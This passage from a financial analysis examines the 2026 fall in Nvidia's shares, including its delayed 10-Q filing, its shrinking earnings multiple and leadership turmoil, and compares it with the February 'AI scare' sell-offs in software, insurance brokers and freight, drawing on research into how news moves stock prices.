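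After-hours prices help a little to separate the effect of the filing delay from that of the OpenAI news. Nvidia confirmed the delay on Friday evening, and its shares fell another 3.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). The OpenAI news was hours old by then, so the extra fall was probably a response to the filing. Investors already expected a delay, which suggests that the reasons Nvidia gave for it were worse than they had hoped.

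The late document is the 10-Q, a longer version of the results that American companies must file with the SEC every quarter. Nvidia usually files it on the day it publishes its results. The company now told the SEC that it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors before they reach the accounts. A weakness is material if a serious error could get through. Nvidia said this was because senior managers had set the wrong tone and had not reported relationships as company policy required.

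The company said these weaknesses had not led to any misstatement in its earlier accounts. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought this removed the bigger risk. But Nvidia also warned that a future error might go undetected. It was rechecking certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, including their effect on its accounts. According to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026), the board's investigation had expanded to cover the former head of sales and possible breaches of export controls.

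Nvidia told investors to stop relying on the opinion of its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, on the company's controls, but it did not withdraw its revenue or profit figures. Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) makes the warning sound more alarming by referring simply to earlier reports that the auditor had prepared.

Nvidia last missed this deadline in 2006, during a review of how it had accounted for employees' share options. It later had to correct three years of accounts.

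### A higher profit and a much lower multiple

On 26 February, Nvidia's shares sold for $184.89. The company had earned an adjusted $1.62 a share in its latest quarter. Four such quarters would make $6.48, so the price was 28.5 times annual earnings at that rate. On 20 November the shares sold for $125.53, which was 11.7 times the $10.72 a share that Nvidia would earn in four quarters at its latest rate.

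Profit per share had risen 65% and the multiple had fallen 59%. Multiplying the two gives the change in price:

1.65 × 0.41 = 0.68, or a fall of 32%.

Had investors still been willing to pay 28.5 times profit, the shares would have cost about $306.

The later profit figure deducts share-based pay and the earlier one does not. Nvidia has published profit for the quarter to July 2025 both ways, at $1.05 a share without the deduction (Nvidia's release of November 2025) and $1.01 with it (Nvidia's release of August 2026). Subtracting the same 4 cents from the earlier figure of $1.62 gives $1.58 and a February multiple of 29.3. On that basis, profit rose 70% and the multiple fell 60%, so the change of definition makes the contrast look slightly smaller than it was.

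The next table applies the same calculation to other dates, without the 4-cent correction.

| Date | Share price | Latest quarterly profit per share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | $184.89 | $1.62 | 28.5 |
| 25 August | $213.05 | $1.87 | 28.5 |
| 6 October, record | $243.37 | $2.22 | 27.4 |
| 11 November | about $174 | $2.22 | 19.6 |
| 20 November | $125.53 | $2.68 | 11.7 |
| 23 November | about $165 | $2.68 | 15.4 |
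| 4 December | about $138.75 | $2.68 | 12.9 |

Until early October the share price followed profits. If the price-to-earnings multiple is a fair measure of the doubts of February and March, they persisted without getting much worse. Nearly all of the fall in the multiple took place in less than seven weeks.

At the October record, Nvidia's shares traded at only about 17 times the profit that analysts expected over the next 12 months, a multiple that Bloomberg described as close to the lowest in years.

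A multiple of 11.7 is very low for a company whose revenue has just doubled. It implies growth of 1.5% a year for ever, using the steady-growth formula from the discussion of software shares with a discount rate of 10% and $10.72 as next year's profit. The February multiple implies 6.5%. Alternatively, investors may have expected the same growth as before but raised the discount rate from 10% to 15% because the company looked much riskier.

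The November price looks even stranger next to Nvidia's own forecasts. If the company meets its guidance for the January quarter at the same profit margin, it will earn about $9.80 a share in fiscal 2027. Growth of 70% would raise that to about $16.60 in fiscal 2028, and the November price of $125.53 is only 7.6 times that amount. Anyone who sold at that price must have disbelieved the forecast, expected profits to drop soon after fiscal 2028, or had some other reason to sell.

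### How much each worry contributed

The order of events gives a rough way to divide up the fall. The shares lost about $112 between their highest close and 20 November, of which $64, or 57%, came before Huang resigned and $48 from the day he resigned. They regained $40 when he returned.

Doubts about AI spending could account for most of the $64. The figure is an upper limit, because the reports about Huang began before he resigned and share prices in general were falling. Nvidia's customers had raised their budgets for 2026, so the doubts must have been about 2027 and later. Nvidia also had more to lose from a drop in demand than it did in February, because it had promised its suppliers far more money. By August it had promised $160 billion for memory alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

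Competition had no visible effect on Nvidia's results. If customers had good alternatives to its chips, Nvidia would probably have had to cut its prices, but its gross margin was 75.0% in January and 74.9% in October. Data center revenue grew 110% over the year to October. Investors may still have feared that rivals would take a larger share later, which would have affected Nvidia's share price in much the same way as doubts about spending. Comparing Nvidia with AMD and Broadcom, as was done for 26 February, would help to distinguish the two.

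On 20 November Nvidia's market value fell below that of Alphabet, which designs its own AI chips, for the first time since April 2024. Alphabet was worth $3.24 trillion that day, far less than Nvidia had been worth in October. The change in rank therefore came mainly from the fall in Nvidia's value, which makes it weaker evidence of competition than it seems.

Leadership explains at most the $40 that the shares regained on 23 November, or about 36% of the $112. Subtracting $5 for a general rise of 4% leaves $35, or 31%. That figure still includes relief about Huang's legal position. It also reflects the sudden removal of a chief executive, with no successor and a board under pressure, which probably had a larger effect than a planned retirement would have.

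That leaves $8 to $13 for the SEC's inquiry and everything else, which seems small compared with the 14% fall on the day of the Reuters report. The inquiry may have frightened investors more while Nvidia had no permanent chief executive. If so, any division between the two worries is partly arbitrary. Still, the shares rose by almost a third on 23 November, even though the inquiry was as open as it had been the Friday before.

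The accounting worry also cannot explain the low multiple by itself, unless the accounts were very wrong. For $125.53 to be 28.5 times profit, Nvidia would have had to earn $1.10 a share in the October quarter, 59% less than it reported. Nobody had suggested an error that large. The more realistic danger is that investors pay less for profits they cannot fully trust, as the Swissquote analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya argued after the filing was delayed.

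This danger had grown by early December. Nvidia's problems with its controls were now official, and the credit-rating agency S&P had put the company on watch for a possible downgrade, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Huang's testimony to Congress had little lasting effect on the share price. *Nvidia-Aktie unter Druck* (2026) put the loss for the week to Friday 4 December at almost 8%, about the same as on that day alone.

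Analysts were waiting to see whether Nvidia would reclassify its business with Megaspeed as related-party transactions, which would require it to disclose their size. Nvidia said it would file the late report within the five-day extension, which ran to Wednesday 9 December.

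## What the falls have in common and where they differ

The triggers for the falls of February 2026 ranged from a full set of company accounts to no announcement at all. For each industry, the table gives one company's first-day fall, then compares later prices with those just before the fall. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Fall | Trigger | New facts | First day | About a month later | By late 2026 |
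|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and legal data, 3 February | Anthropic's plug-ins | A small product update that showed what Anthropic planned to sell | Thomson Reuters −16% | No recovery; software fell until April | Software close to its level at the start of the year |
| Insurance brokers, 9 February | Press release about a ChatGPT app | None; the app was six days old | WTW −12% | Still lower in mid-April | – |
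| Wealth managers, 10 February | Altruist's tax tool | One new feature in a program for advisers | Raymond James −8.9% | – | – |
| Property services, 11 February | None | None | CBRE −12% | Little recovery | – |
| Freight, 12 February | Algorhythm's press release | A claim that investors could hardly check | C.H. Robinson −15% | – | 26% below its February record at the end of September |
| Whole market, 23 February | Citrini's essay | Almost none | S&P 500 −1.0% | Full recovery within two days | 7% higher |
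| Nvidia, 26 February | Quarterly results | Accounts and a forecast | −5.5% | 11% lower | 29% lower |

The size of a fall had little to do with how much investors had just learned. Nvidia's shares fell 5.5% after it published detailed accounts, while C.H. Robinson's fell 15% after a tiny company made an unproven claim. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had described its plug-ins as a relatively minor update.

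Later prices are a poor test of whether the sellers were right, because other events also affect them. Nvidia's shares stood at $174.63 on 20 March, according to Trading Economics' *Nvidia Stock Price Hits 6-week Low* (2026). By 14 April they were back above their pre-results price, according to Stock Alarm's figures, and ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026* gives a high of $235.74 a month later. By December they were again far below the February price, partly for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

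Some estimates of the losses also combine the effects of two fears, that AI would replace software and that it would cost too much. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) put the loss in the S&P 500 software and services index at about $1 trillion since 28 January. Microsoft, the largest company in that index, published its results that evening, and its shares fell partly because it was spending so much on data centers. Some of the $1 trillion loss therefore came from the fear about AI's cost.

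### How both fears can come true

A technology can ruin the companies it replaces without making its sellers rich, so the fear that AI would earn too little is compatible with the fear that it would take other companies' business. Peterson (2026) points out in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that AI developers may not keep the gains even from a highly productive technology. Companies that control distribution or manufacturing may take some of the profit, and customers may get the rest through lower prices.

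Suppose an industry charges its customers $100 billion a year and has costs of $70 billion. AI companies could do the same work for $20 billion a year in running costs, plus $10 billion a year for data centers they have already built. A single AI seller might charge $80 billion. If many sellers compete, each would rather accept a low price than leave its chips idle, so the price could drop to $25 billion, which would cover the running costs but only half the cost of the data centers.

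Existing companies might instead build AI into their own products. In the table's last row, they still charge $100 billion a year, pay the AI sellers $35 billion and cut their other costs to $30 billion.

| | Existing companies' profit | AI sellers' profit | Customers' savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| AI works and has one seller | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| AI works and has many sellers | 0 | −5 | 75 |
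| Existing companies build AI into their products | 35 | 5 | 0 |

Both fears come true when AI works and many companies sell it. Customers then receive nearly all the benefit.

Peterson's calculations show how much competition matters to AI developers. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, when its revenue was running at about $24 billion a year. If they want a return of 15% a year and OpenAI eventually keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as free cash flow, it needs yearly revenue of $797 billion in ten years' time to justify that price. If competition reduces the 40 cents to 25, it needs $1.32 trillion. These figures depend heavily on the return investors want. If they want 10% a year, OpenAI would need only $571 billion, even keeping 25 cents of each dollar.

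Developers also have fixed costs like those in the example. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. If demand falls short, a company with such commitments has good reason to cut its prices.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also thought that investments in a useful technology could still turn out badly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the BIS accepted studies showing time savings of 20% to 50% on particular tasks, but compared the AI boom with earlier investment booms that ended in recessions.

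### Where the fears conflict

The two fears are harder to reconcile for Nvidia than for the companies that sell AI services. When competition makes AI cheap, people use more of it, which requires more chips. Nvidia suffers only when the AI sellers or their investors run out of money or become unwilling to keep spending it. Anyone who sold both Nvidia and software shares because of competition was therefore betting that AI sellers would first buy enough chips to ruin software companies and then cut their orders.

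If AI disappoints, Nvidia loses sales but software companies keep their customers, so the fears conflict completely. Consistent with this, Nvidia and software shares moved in opposite directions on 26 February, but they fell together on 3 February.

Uncertainty can explain a day like 3 February. An investor who was sure that existing companies would build AI into their products might now see a 10% chance that AI disappoints and a 10% chance that many sellers compete. The existing companies' expected profit then drops from $35 billion to $31 billion, and the AI sellers' from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. This investor has reason to sell both kinds of share while still thinking it 80% likely that neither fear is justified.

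Differing views among investors do not fully explain on their own why both Nvidia and software shares fell. If people who doubted AI moved their money from Nvidia to software, and people who believed in it did the opposite, their trades would partly cancel out. Both groups of shares would fall only if much of the money went elsewhere.

Investors moved from the largest technology companies into banks, energy, materials and smaller companies between late November and early March, according to BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026). Individual share prices also became much more volatile than the market as a whole, as one would expect if investors agreed that AI would matter a great deal but disagreed about which companies it would help.

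Over the year, the two fears mostly alternated. On 24 February the newsletter Opening Bell Daily wrote that opinion had swung from "historic bubble" to "existential anti-bubble", and within two days reporters were blaming Nvidia's fall on the old fear of a bubble. Jose (2026) reported in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that software shares reached their highest prices of the year in October because analysts had raised their profit forecasts. By late November Max Uleer of Deutsche Bank thought investors were as wary of chip companies as they had been of software companies six to nine months earlier, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported.

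### Research on news and price moves

Economists have long tried to trace price moves to news, with mixed success. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988), Cutler, Poterba and Summers studied the American stock market as a whole in three ways. They began with monthly figures from 1926 to 1985 for seven measures, including dividends, industrial production and interest rates. They forecast each measure from past data and counted the difference between the forecast and the actual figure as news. This news explained less than a fifth of the variance in monthly returns. When they also allowed for investors knowing something about the following months' figures, it explained between 29% and 39%.

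They then looked at 49 major political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, up or down, compared with 0.56% on all days. It fell 4.4% after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The average probably exaggerates the effect of such events, because the economists included only those that *The New York Times* had described as affecting the market.

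Finally, Cutler and colleagues listed the 50 largest one-day moves since 1946 and the newspaper's explanation for each. A few had an obvious cause, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, when the market fell 6.6%. But for a fall of 6.7% in September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". They concluded that it was difficult to explain even half of the variation in share prices with public news about profits and interest rates.

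They suggested two other causes. Investors may change their minds when they re-examine old facts or hear a new argument. Many investors also treat the price itself as information, so a small amount of selling can persuade others that something is wrong.

Later studies reached different conclusions. CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* reported that the economist Bradford Cornell repeated the exercise with more recent data, found that the unexplained moves had become larger, and thought "the mystery has deepened". But Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues used software to sort news by type and tone in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, and found a much stronger link between relevant news and prices. Some moves that seem unexplained may therefore have causes that earlier researchers failed to measure.

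Old news can also move a price when more people notice it. In 2001, the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev described an extreme case. A Sunday newspaper article about possible cancer drugs sent shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed from about $12 on Friday to nearly $52 at Monday's close, and other biotechnology shares rose too. The journal *Nature* and several newspapers had reported the same research more than five months earlier. EntreMed's shares closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks.

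### Studies of AI announcements

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) used an event study to test the effect of Anthropic's announcement about old COBOL programs. From 23 to 25 February, eight companies that maintain or modernize old computer systems, including IBM, did 6.4% worse on average than seven large software and cloud companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies did 2.6% worse, although cheaper modernization should help them.

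Nearly all of the difference arose on Monday 23 February. Starting the count on Tuesday reduces the eight companies' shortfall to 0.9% and turns the financial companies' shortfall into a small gain. For most of these companies, the study therefore cannot separate the effects of the COBOL announcement from those of Citrini's essay and the new tariffs. American Express, which the essay named, was one of the sixteen financial companies. Gong presents the results as exploratory. How often a company mentioned old technology in its filings did not reliably predict how far its shares fell.

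Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They ranked companies by how closely their shares had moved with this growth. Shares in the top fifth later beat those in the bottom fifth by 0.60% a week, and by 1.7% in the five days around the release of a leading model.

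Excluding the weeks with such releases still left a gap of 0.34% per week. Investors therefore seem to have kept revising their views of who would gain from AI even when there was no major launch. This fits the software decline, which began months before the plug-ins. However, OpenRouter handles only about 2% of AI use, much of it probably by software developers. The data also end just as software shares began to recover.

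Another study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), finds that companies' exposure to news about certain AI risks is related to their share returns. The peaks it finds in risk news come mainly from laws and government policy, so the study is less useful for judging reactions to products.

### Which February falls fit the research

The fall in insurance brokers' shares most resembles EntreMed's rise, because a press release drew attention to an app that anyone could already have used. The brokers' shares were still low in April, but this does not necessarily mean that the sellers had learned something important, since EntreMed's shares stayed high for weeks on old news.

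The fall in property companies' shares is closest to the moves without news that Cutler and colleagues listed. In 1946 a newspaper could report that it saw no reason for a fall, but by February 2026 reporters could call a similar fall part of the "AI scare trade", which made it seem explained. Selling may also have spread because investors treated prices as information. Someone who saw brokers' shares fall on Monday and wealth managers' on Tuesday could reasonably wonder on Wednesday which industry was next.

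The fall after Citrini's essay fits the idea that a new argument can move prices without new facts. Prices recovered quickly, which suggests that the argument persuaded few people for long or had less to do with the fall than reporters thought.

In the software fall, legal publishers were among the companies that fell furthest on 3 February, so the legal plug-in probably affected which shares fell most. Whether it started the decline is less clear. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, acknowledged that some readers would think it pointless to blame a market fall on a single trigger. She also reported that Anthropic said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. That is more than one for every trading day, so a reporter could have found a recent Anthropic launch to blame for almost any fall.

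Software shares also fell on 9 April, after Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos, that had found thousands of security flaws, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). This trigger was more substantial because it was real news about what AI could do, but it was still hard to tell which companies it would hurt. Companies selling security software went on to do very well.

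Nvidia's fall differs from all of these because investors received a lot of new information at a time they knew in advance. It is puzzling that the price fell, since the news was nearly all good. If doubts about spending in 2027 were the cause, the fall fits Cutler and colleagues' suggestion that investors sometimes change their minds about facts they already have.
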